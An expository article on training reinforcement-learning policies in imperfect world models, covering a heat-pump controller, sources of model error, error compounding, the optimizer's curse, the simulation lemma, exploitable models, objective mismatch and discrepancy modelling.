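# Acting on a world model known to be imperfect: how a learned policy should represent model error, and when it should be cautious or ask a person

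## Policies, world models and the kinds of error

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what an agent has observed. Today the rule is usually a neural network, which engineers train by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a score for their results and adjusts the network towards higher scores. This takes many trials, and trials on real equipment are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Most are therefore run in a world model, meaning a simulator, a learned predictor or a forecast that estimates what would follow an action.

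People who build world models often know a good deal about how their models are wrong. A building simulator may predict temperatures two degrees too low every spring, and a wind forecast may come with a ten-year record of its errors. A policy trained as if the model were exact can fail in the real world, but one that allows for every conceivable error may never do anything useful. Robust reinforcement learning, Bayesian reinforcement learning and the ensemble methods of weather forecasting each offer a way to use what is known about a model's errors, and they share a few basic terms.

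### One controller, term by term

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to heat an occupied house in Madrid. A heat pump warms water that runs through pipes under the floors. Every 30 minutes, the policy chooses a water temperature between 25 and 45 °C and a valve position for each floor circuit.

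The state is everything about the house and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The policy gets only an observation, the part of the state that sensors and clocks measure: indoor temperatures and humidity, the weather outside, and the date and hour. Heat stored in the floor, for example, is part of the state, but a wall thermometer does not measure it.

After each step the policy receives a reward $r$, here always a penalty made of an energy part and a discomfort part:

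$$r = -\left[\, w \cdot \frac{aE}{\sqrt{1+D}} + (1-w) \cdot bD \,\right]$$

$E$ is the electrical power the heat pump draws, and $D$ is the average number of degrees by which the rooms are outside their comfort limits. The constants $a$ and $b$ put both parts on a similar scale, and $w$ (0.75 for this house) sets the weight on energy. The square root makes electricity count for less while people are uncomfortable, halving the energy penalty when the rooms average three degrees outside the limits.

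The policy is trained to maximize the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty one day (48 steps) ahead still counts about 62% as much as the same penalty now. This matters for floor heating because a floor takes hours to warm or cool.

The remaining component is the transition model, the function that maps a state and an action to the next state. Nobody knows this function for a real house, so training used EnergyPlus, a building-physics simulator, with a digital copy of the house. The policy made more than a million decisions over 200 simulated heating seasons, each running from 15 November to 15 March. Collecting the same amount of experience in the real house would have taken 200 years.

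### Simulators, learned models and forecasts

EnergyPlus computes temperatures from physical laws and a description of the building. Another approach is to fit a predictor to measurements. In *Counter-Dyna*, Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how much a room's temperature changes in the next hour. They let a heating policy practise against this network between episodes in a standard simulated test house, which served as the real environment. Five weeks of interaction with the test house were enough, whereas earlier methods of this kind had used six to twelve months.

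Forecasts enter the same controller as inputs: outdoor temperature and electricity price for the next six hours. A weather forecast alone falls short of a world model in the sense of Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, who require that predictions respond to the agent's actions, that they run on for many steps and that somebody uses them to decide. Switching on a heat pump does not change the weather. So Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues split the state in two. The network predicts room temperature, which actions affect, and the program copies weather and prices from the record. A forecast becomes a world model once somebody joins it to a rule for what the agent's own actions do. (The copied record also served as a perfect forecast, which no real controller has. The paper lists this among its limitations.)

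To a reinforcement learning researcher, these differences are secondary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a model as a transition law plus a reward function, "a simulator you can call". The training program supplies a state and an action and gets back a next state and a reward. It then feeds the predicted state back in with a new action, and repeating this produces a sequence called a rollout. In all three cases, training raises the return inside the model, but the owner of the house cares about the return in the real house. The two returns can differ greatly when a policy scores well by relying on the model's errors. Researchers call this model exploitation.

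### Four sources of error

The simplest kind of prediction error comes from a wrong estimate of the current state. The ensemble at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, consists of one unperturbed forecast and 50 that mostly start from slightly different estimates of today's atmosphere, because instruments cannot measure it exactly. In the house, the heat in the floor is unmeasured, so a prediction can start from a wrong estimate of it.

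A model can also have the right form but wrong parameter values. Engineers often model a building as a small circuit of thermal resistances and heat capacities and tune the values to measurements. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling controllers, describes a policy that was trained on such a circuit and then installed in a real building, where it kept temperatures 68% better than the best rule-based controller over a two-month cooling season. A policy can therefore still work when some of the model's values are wrong. Manjavacas and colleagues tested this directly in an earlier simulated house by changing the insulation, windows and materials after the policy was trained. Average discomfort stayed near 0.1 °C in most variants and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, though energy use rose in all of them.

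Missing physics or structure is a different kind of error, because no choice of parameters can supply what the model leaves out. The Madrid policy controlled the real heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026, and sunshine repeatedly warmed rooms to or past their upper limits while their valves were fully shut. Manjavacas and colleagues name solar gains, and their interaction with the walls and windows, as a main mismatch between the digital copy and the house. EnergyPlus does simulate sunlight, so wrong parameters may explain part of the mismatch, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Weather models are a clearer example because their grids are too coarse to contain individual clouds, so a formula has to approximate the clouds' effect.

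The last source of error is randomness in the world, such as somebody turning up a thermostat. No model of a house can predict when its occupants will feel cold, so in training each room's target temperature had a 5% chance of changing at every step.

It is hard to tell these sources of error apart using forecast errors alone. Vonich and Hakim had earlier cut the ten-day error of GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model, by an average of 86% over 732 forecasts by adjusting the starting state after the fact. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) shows that much of this adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When a second model, Pangu-Weather, started from the same adjusted states, its average improvement peaked at 21%. Adjusting GraphCast's weights instead of the starting state improved its forecasts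 about as much as adjusting the state had. The gap between the two models shrank from 64% to 10% only when the procedure was restricted to starting-state changes that helped both. Most builders of policies do not have a second, independent model with which to make this comparison.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

Statisticians sort uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not reduce, as with the thermostat. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. It includes errors in starting states and parameter values, which better sensors or longer records reduce. The boundary between the two kinds depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to a spectator but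 close to predictable for somebody who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, clouds too small for a weather model's grid are effectively random within that model.

Missing structure does not fit neatly into either category. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines the problem exactly. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ is correctly specified if some value $\theta^*$ generates data just as the world does, and misspecified if no value does. Collecting more data generally does not fix misspecification.

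A crude heating model shows why. Suppose a house loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. On a typical winter day it is 15 degrees colder outside than inside and the sun brings in 300 watts, so the heating must deliver 200 × 15 − 300 = 2,700 watts. An engineer fits a model that includes heat loss but not sun. The best fit is 2,700 / 15 = 180 watts per degree, which is wrong but predicts these winter days perfectly. Every further winter of such days makes the engineer more certain of 180. On a spring day when it is 8 degrees colder outside and the sun brings in 1,000 watts, the house needs 200 × 8 − 1,000 = 600 watts, but the model predicts 180 × 8 = 1,440.

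Jewson's account of the general case is similar. With more data, the posterior (the probability distribution over parameter values given by Bayes' rule) narrows around the least bad of the wrong models, but a 95% interval need not cover even that model's parameter values 95% of the time.

*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) shows this in a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, each coupled to 32 fast ones. Its forecast model kept the slow variables and replaced the effect of the fast ones with a cubic curve. The true effect scatters around any such curve, because the slow variables do not determine the fast ones. With plenty of data, the fitted Bayesian distribution over the curve's four coefficients became so narrow that its plot looked like a single line. Forecasts that drew their coefficients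 from this distribution therefore included almost no model uncertainty, even though the scatter had not shrunk. This was partly because they left out a noise term that the fit had also estimated. Still, it is easy to mistake a narrow distribution over coefficients for a small model error.

Misspecification is hard to detect because models that share a flaw can agree. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on resampled data and distrust them where they disagree. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) relies on this method, on the condition that the models have "sufficient model capacity". Ten heating models without a sun term will agree about the spring day, and a policy that relies on any of them will overheat the house. Larger and more flexible models make the problem rarer, though Jewson warns that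 even very complex ones can be misspecified.

### How a small error grows

A policy that plans a day ahead depends on the model's 48th prediction as well as its first, and the 48th starts from the output of the 47th. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a standard bound on what this does. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state. Let $L$ measure how the world treats small differences: two states a distance $d$ apart lead, under the same action, to states at most $L \times d$ apart. If the prediction is off by $e_k$ after $k$ steps, the next step multiplies that error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\epsilon$ of new error, so $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \epsilon$. From a correct start, this gives

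$$e_k \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

Take a model that is never wrong by more than 0.1 °C over half an hour. The bound on its error, in °C, then depends almost entirely on $L$:

| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 (five hours) | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 24 (half a day) | 0.92 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| 48 (one day) | 0.99 | 4.8 | 96 |

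The 96-degree bound is unrealistic because it assumes that every error pushes the same way, and real errors partly cancel. But experiments do show the same pattern across the columns. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks on simple artificial systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems the error soon levelled off, as in the first column. Near the edge of stability, accuracy fell quickly, and beyond it the error diverged too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected the error more than the choice of network did.

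A starting error $e_0$ adds a further $L^k e_0$ to the bound. At $L = 0.9$, less than 1% of it remains at the end of the day, while at $L = 1.1$ it can grow 97-fold. In a house, the effect of a bad temperature reading tends to fade, because a room that is too warm loses heat faster. The atmosphere magnifies small differences, and according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the first ensembles there were based on the idea that uncertainty about the starting state dominates. Random errors in the model were later recognized to degrade forecasts too.

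The weak point of the calculation is $\epsilon$, which has to hold for every state and action the rollout visits. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues ran their learned model on its own outputs for a simulated day, and the temperature error was roughly ten times as large for action sequences outside its training data as for those in it. A policy in training keeps trying new actions, so an $\epsilon$ measured on old data can be far too small.

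### A choice between 10 and 6

A single decision illustrates much of the disagreement between the three fields. The choice is between a gamble, which gives a reward of 10 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and a safe action, which gives a reward of 6. In the house, the gamble might be to leave the heating low because sunshine is forecast, and the safe action to heat anyway.

Model error matters in this choice only when it could change the action. If $p$ were known, the policy should take the gamble whenever $p$ is above 0.6, because the gamble returns $10p$ on average and the safe option returns 6. Suppose the model estimates $p$ at 0.7, and such estimates have been wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction. The gamble's average return is then between 5 and 9, so either option could be better. If the estimate were 0.9 with the same margin of error, $p$ would be at least 0.7 and the gamble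 would still be the better choice.

The gamble involves all three kinds of uncertainty. It sometimes pays nothing even when $p$ is known exactly, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing where $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 is epistemic uncertainty. If the chance of success depends on something the model omits, such as the season, then a model with a single fixed $p$ is misspecified.

A robust method fixes a set of values of $p$ to treat as possible and evaluates the gamble at the worst of them. A Bayesian method puts a probability distribution over those values, evaluates the gamble by its average over the distribution, and updates the distribution as results come in. An ensemble method runs many forecasts with varied starting states and model physics, estimates $p$ as the share of runs in which the gamble succeeds, and corrects that estimate against the record of past forecasts.

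## Why an optimised policy finds its model's errors

The choice between 10 and 6 depended on one estimate, but training compares a great many estimates. The score alone does not show whether a policy is good or the model overestimates the policy.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten policies are all truly worth 0, and a model estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average, so an engineer who picks the policy with the highest estimate expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that selecting the highest estimate leads to this disappointment even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

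Searching more policies makes it worse. Each additional policy is one more draw, which can raise the maximum but never lower it:

| Policies compared, all truly worth 0 | Average estimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The values come from a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The expected maximum for $n$ policies is $n\int x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\phi(x)\,dx$, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a draw below $x$.

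A network in training passes through far more than ten policies, but the bottom row probably exaggerates the network's overestimate. Two heating policies that differ by half a degree rely on nearly the same predictions and share most of their errors, so a million such policies amount to far fewer independent draws. However, training adjusts the policy to raise its predicted score instead of sampling policies at random, so where the model overrates an action, each update makes that action more likely. This is one reason returns predicted inside a learned model tend to be too high.

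The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, as they usually do. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1, and varied the gap between neighbouring true values. According to their 2007 correction, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 when the true values are equal to 0.54 when the gap is 1 and 0.07 when it is 3. The chance of picking the best option rises from a third to 73% and then to 98%. Late in a training run the candidates are often nearly equal, so the expected disappointment is high and the chance of picking the best one is low.

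In these examples the estimate is too high but the choice is still sensible. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that an optimizer can overestimate the value of its decisions without making bad ones. The choice stops being sensible when the model is much more wrong about some policies than about others. If we add to the ten worthless policies an eleventh that is truly worth 1 and that the model predicts exactly, perhaps because it stays close to the training data, the highest-scoring of the ten will still beat the eleventh 82% of the time, so the search favours the policies that the model predicts least accurately.

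Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If we believe true values scatter around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate has an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the adjustment multiplies the estimate by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\tau = 1$, this halves the ten unreliable estimates and leaves the exact one unchanged. The good policy then loses 21% of the time instead of 82%, but the adjustment requires knowing $\sigma$ for each policy.

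### The simulation lemma

The curse describes the average effect of random errors. Kearns and Singh introduced a worst-case result for reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It bounds the gap between the reward a given policy gets in the model and the reward it gets in the world.

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the world, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ its expected return in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The model's predicted reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_R$. The last symbol, $\delta$, is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a room warms up with probability 0.70 and the model has 0.69, then $\delta$ for that prediction is 0.01. The lemma is

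$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. A reward error can change the predicted return by up to $\epsilon_R$ at each of these steps. Transition errors have a larger effect, which scales with the square of the horizon, because at every step they can put the prediction in the wrong state, and everything predicted from there may be wrong too.

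With $\gamma = 0.99$, perfect reward predictions and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. No policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, even though the model places 99% of the probability correctly at every step.

Part of this is slack in the formula. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh $\delta$ of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps, at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of the probability is in the right place, and this gives

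$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

With the same numbers, the bound is 100 − 50.3 = 49.7. It cannot be improved further, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, a state in the world gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the model that state has a 1% chance per step of leading to a dead end with no reward.

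The lemma compares one policy's value in the model with its value in the world, but a builder wants to know how much worse the policy trained in the model is than the best policy for the world. This loss can be twice the lemma's bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value by the full bound and overestimate the trained policy's value by the same amount. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss can reach 99.5 out of a possible 100, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ it can reach only 1.7 out of 10.

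### Reversed rankings

A large error in value does no harm if it is the same for every policy. The damage comes when the model puts two policies in the wrong order, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build their definition on this. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy in the world and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if the set of available policies contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

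$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

For example, in the heating model without a sun term, a policy that delivers 1,440 watts on the spring day scores better than one that delivers 600 watts, but it does worse in the actual house.

Their main theorem is that such pairs are unavoidable, with two exceptions, when the policy set is large enough to contain an open region. In an open region, slightly raising or lowering the probability of any action in any state gives another policy in the set. The exceptions are the trivial case in which all policies have the same return, in the world or in the model, and the case in which the model ranks all policies exactly as the world does.

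The proof uses the directions in which a small change to the policy increases $J$ and $\hat J$ fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, there is a change that raises one return and lowers the other, and taking a small step each way along it gives two policies that the returns rank in opposite orders. To avoid such reversals in an open region of policies, the directions must agree throughout it. But with finitely many states and actions, each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout even a small open region, the two returns must order all policies the same way. A model that misorders any pair of policies is therefore exploitable within every open region.

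Keeping only good policies doesn't help either, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best. It holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies too.

Reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a badly chosen reward while failing at the real goal, has the same structure as model exploitation. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a pair of policies whose order reverses between two reward functions, rather than between two transition models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that any case of model exploitation can be turned into reward hacking by keeping the true transitions and inventing a reward for whatever $\pi'$ visits more often than $\pi$. The conversion does not work in the other direction. Suppose the true reward is for pressing the left button and the mistaken one is for pressing the right button, and that one policy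 always presses left while the other always presses right. The mistaken reward reverses their order, but no error in the transitions can do so, because neither reward depends on the state.

The parallel also fails for finite lists of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but useful stand-in with no reversals always exists on such a list (Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a missing condition that excludes a degenerate case). Transition models have no such guarantee. The counterexample has two states and three policies, of which one always earns the full reward, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. The guarantee fails there only because every possible transition model ranks the three correctly, so no imperfect ranking exists. It is still unknown when reversals can be ruled out on other finite lists. The theory therefore gives little help to someone choosing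 among five heating schedules, though they can at least try all five in the house.

### The safe horizon

A reversal matters little if the two policies are nearly equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask when a model can be free of reversals larger than a margin $m$, where a reversal counts only if the world favours one policy by more than $m$ and the model favours the other by more than $m$. Starting from Lobel and Parr's bound, they derive the longest effective horizon at which this is guaranteed:

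$$H(m,\delta) = \frac{(1+m) + \sqrt{(1-m)^2 + 4m/\delta}}{2}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a margin of $m = 1$ is the most a policy can earn in one step. For $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, or five and a half hours for a heating policy that acts every half hour. Planning over 100 steps with the same margin would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0001. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{m/\delta}$, so planning ten times as far requires $\delta$ to be a hundred times smaller. Limits on rollout length are based on the same trade-off between horizon and model accuracy.

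It is easy to read too much into these theorems. The one about large policy sets does not give the size of the reversal, and the two policies involved may be ones that no training run would reach. A model can contain many reversals and still rank the policy that is best in the real world first. Among policies whose true returns are all within 0.1 of the best, a wrong choice lowers the return by at most 0.1. But a trainer can only list the policies that are near the best in the model, and some of those may do poorly in the real world. The safe horizon holds for the worst model with a given $\delta$, so an ordinary model may support much longer plans. $\delta$ is also a maximum over every state and action, which hardly anyone can measure outside a toy problem. The results also assume that there are finitely many states and that the policy observes them fully, which is not true of a house whose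 floors hold unmeasured heat.

### Objective mismatch

If a model only needs to rank policies correctly, its average prediction error is at best an indirect measure of its quality. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a three-state example in which the model misplaces up to 14% of the probability and still ranks a whole family of policies correctly. Conversely, control can be worse with a model that predicts more accurately.

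Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers train the model only to predict the next state, but then use it to earn reward. The researchers started with a learned model of a cart balancing a pole, which a planner used to earn a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to the network's last layer alone, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood that the model assigned to held-out data rose slightly. A small change in the model's prediction at one moment of the swing was enough to mislead the planner.

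That was a deliberate attack, and ordinary training does not search for such changes. But the same paper also compared 1,000 cart-and-pole models and 2,400 models of a running robot, all trained in the usual way. Higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to go with higher reward, but likelihood on data spread over all possible states showed no clear relation to reward. This suggests measuring a model's error in the states a good policy will visit. Giving more weight to errors near an expert's path helped when data were scarce, though it requires knowing that path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many remedies proposed since.

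The mismatch persists in newer models. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy*, studied LeWorldModel, which predicts a compressed code for the next camera image instead of the image itself. They continued its training on a simulated block-pushing task and tested planning after each pass through the data. The first pass cut the one-step error by 32% and raised success from 90% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the remaining error by 11%, but success changed by only 0.2 points. Across the 15 checkpoints (five passes in each of three training runs), the correlation between error and success was −0.01. Success still had room to improve from starting positions that were rare in the training data, where it rose from 80% to 89% after the first pass and ended at 87.5%. In a different task, walking between two rooms, the error fell by 93% and success fell by 0.7 points.

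Cheung and He used 50 test episodes per evaluation, too few to detect gains below roughly four points. Their results are good evidence that further accuracy soon brings little benefit, but weaker evidence that it brings none.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel on the two-room task and compared three versions whose one-step errors spanned a sevenfold range. The more accurate versions were better at reaching nearby goals, but for distant goals the least accurate version succeeded 80% of the time and the others 26% and 14%. Each figure comes from a single training run on a single task, so the exact order may be luck. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traces the failure on distant goals to the objective the planner optimized and concludes that the model needed no improvement.

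Other kinds of world model show a similar gap. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video-generating models by having agents use them to act, and found that visual realism mattered less than how well the actions controlled the predicted video. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained language agents to predict their next observation in text-based tasks, then repeated the training with mismatched observations in place of the true ones. Prediction accuracy fell by between 15% and 62%, but the share of tasks solved on the first attempt differed by less than 3%.

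### Bias and noise in predicted rewards

Errors also differ in whether repetition removes them. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) worked this out for research agents, language models that write and run machine-learning code for data-science competitions. Running each solution takes a separate machine and real computing time, so they let a world model predict the score instead. Their world model was the same language model as the agent, prompted to estimate how a solution would do. They write the predicted score as

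$$\hat r = r + b + \xi,$$

where $r$ is the score that a real run would give, $b$ is a bias that stays the same however often one asks, and $\xi$ is noise that averages to zero.

Training raises the probability of solutions that score above the average of their group. After $T$ updates with step size $\eta$, the expected gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score is at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{\eta\mu}{4}\right)^{T}\Delta_0 \;+\; O(M^2B^2) \;+\; O(\eta V).$$

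$\Delta_0$ is the gap at the start, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the score pushes the agent towards the optimum. $M$ limits how sharply one update can respond to a single solution, $B$ is the largest bias, and $V$ is the variance of the updates, which grows with the noise. The first term shrinks as training goes on. Smaller steps reduce the noise term, but they also make the first term shrink more slowly, so the price of noise is time. The bias term contains neither $T$ nor $\eta$, and no amount of training removes it. (The proof assumes that the score has no poor local optimum in which training could get stuck, which is a lot to assume of a language model. A bias shared by every solution in a group would also be harmless, because it cancels when the program subtracts the group's average.)

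The errors in the ten-policy example are random and independent across policies, but they act as bias in training because the simulator is fixed. If it overrates a policy by 1.54, it will do so again at the next query. Averaging a thousand rollouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that error.

To correct the predicted scores, Yang and colleagues ran the code for about 10% of the groups. They used these pairs of predicted and real scores to fit a curve that converts one into the other, which addresses the bias. Against the noise, they gave more weight to groups with real scores whenever the predictions were less reliable. They trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and tested them on competitions held out from training. The score is the average percentile on the human leaderboard:

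| Source of rewards | 4B: GPU-hours | 4B: percentile | 9B: GPU-hours | 9B: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| World model only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| World model, 10% real runs, both corrections | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

Using the uncorrected world model cut computing time by a factor of three but lowered the scores by two to three points, and the corrections more than recovered that loss. Mixing in the real scores without any correction was not enough, at 13.5 and 16.8. On this benchmark and a second one, correcting only the bias added 2.2 to 2.8 points to that mixture, and correcting only the noise added 0.9 to 1.7. The theory also predicts that correcting the bias helps more.

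The bias correction cannot reverse the order of two predicted scores, because the fitted curve never decreases. It can only change the size of the gap between them. If the world model ranks a worse solution above a better one, the corrected scores keep that order or, at best, tie. The agent can learn the right order only from the groups with real runs.

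## Measuring a model's error and building an ensemble from it

Yang and colleagues could correct their world model's scores only because they had some real runs to compare them with. Any estimate of a model's error starts with pairs of predictions and real outcomes. For example, an engineer can run a heating simulator on last winter's weather and valve settings, then subtract the predicted room temperatures from the thermometer readings. Statisticians call these differences residuals.

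### What to record

The average residual is the model's bias, and the standard deviation gives the typical size of the errors around that bias. On their own, these two numbers can make predictable errors look like random noise. Suppose a room turns out 1.5 °C warmer than predicted in the quarter of hours that are sunny, and 0.5 °C cooler than predicted in the rest. The average residual is zero and the standard deviation is 0.87 °C, but anyone who knows whether the sun is out can predict the error exactly. The record therefore has to include the hour, the season, the weather, the action taken and how far ahead the prediction was.

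ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, has errors of this kind that vary with the time of day. According to *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025), the 2026 upgrade lets the correction for these errors vary as a simple wave over the 12-hour window in which the centre takes in observations. With this change, short forecasts of the temperature two metres above the ground were 3% closer to the measurements.

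Errors are also correlated in time and space. A wind forecast that is too low this morning will probably be too low this afternoon, and also 50 kilometres away. A record of errors therefore contains less information than its length suggests. If the correlation between daily errors decays exponentially, reaching 0.37 after three days, neighbouring days have a correlation of $\phi = e^{-1/3} = 0.72$, and $n$ days carry about as much information as $n(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$ independent ones. A 100-day heating season then gives the equivalent of about 17 independent errors.

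Persistence also determines how fast errors build up in a rollout. Suppose the heating model's error in each half-hour step has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and the errors simply add up:

| How long an error lasts | Typical total error after one day (48 steps) |
|---|---|
| Redrawn at every step | 0.69 °C |
| Correlation falls to 37% after six hours | 2.95 °C |
| Never changes | 4.80 °C |

An engineer who measured only the size of the one-step errors could not tell these three cases apart.

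Residuals also include error from sources other than the model. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2016) defines model error as the error that would remain if a forecast had started from the exact true state. Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, and estimating it requires the forecast model, so every residual mixes model error with error in the starting state. Vonich and Hakim encountered this problem with GraphCast.

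### A structured error term

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave the model's error its own term in the equation:

$$y_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a measurement made under conditions $x_i$, and $\eta(x_i,\theta)$ is the simulator's output for those conditions with parameter values $\theta$. The factor $\rho$ rescales the output, and many later users set it to 1. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn afresh for each measurement. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the simulator's remaining error under conditions $x$ with its best parameter values, and it is the same each time those conditions are repeated.

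Since the formula for $\delta$ is unknown, Kennedy and O'Hagan modeled it as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A common version sets the covariance of $\delta$ at two conditions to $\sigma^2 e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the discrepancy, and $\ell$ is the distance over which it changes. Close to past measurements, the residuals determine $\delta$ well. At a distance of $3\ell$ the correlation is only 0.01, so the estimate of $\delta$ returns to zero and its uncertainty returns to $\sigma$.

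The heating model without a sun term shows what this achieves. A heat loss of 180 watts per degree with no discrepancy fits the winter days perfectly, and so does the true loss of 200 with a discrepancy of −300 watts for the missing sun. The data cannot separate the two. On the spring day, the model without a discrepancy predicts 1,440 watts with great confidence. With the true heat loss and a $\sigma$ of 500 watts, the prediction is 200 × 8 = 1,600 watts, give or take 500. That is further from the real need of 600, but a policy can at least tell that the number is unreliable. (The conditions $x$ must include something that distinguishes the spring day from the winter ones. If they don't, the discrepancy will be just as confident as the model.)

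Adding a discrepancy term does not by itself reveal the right parameters. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014, *Learning About Physical Parameters*) found that, for a simple simulated machine, ignoring the discrepancy gave a precise but wrong parameter value, while a vague discrepancy term gave a wide range. The range narrowed around the true value only when they added realistic knowledge of how the discrepancy behaved.

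For a policy, the term belongs inside the rollout, because an error in one step changes where the next step starts:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \delta(s_t, a_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

### Residuals from a racing drone

Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, Swift, steers a small four-rotor drone through a course of gates using only an onboard camera and motion sensors. They trained the policy in an idealized simulator, then flew the drone around the real course for about 50 seconds while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. From this flight, they calculated two sets of residuals.

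One set was the difference between the drone's position as estimated from its sensors and its true position. This error drifts and differs from flight to flight, so the researchers fitted Gaussian processes to it, and the simulator could then draw new drifts that changed smoothly over time. The other set was the difference between the motion the simulator predicted and the motion the drone made. Those errors mostly repeat under the same conditions, so it was enough to average the residuals from the five most similar moments in the recording, which is a simpler method.

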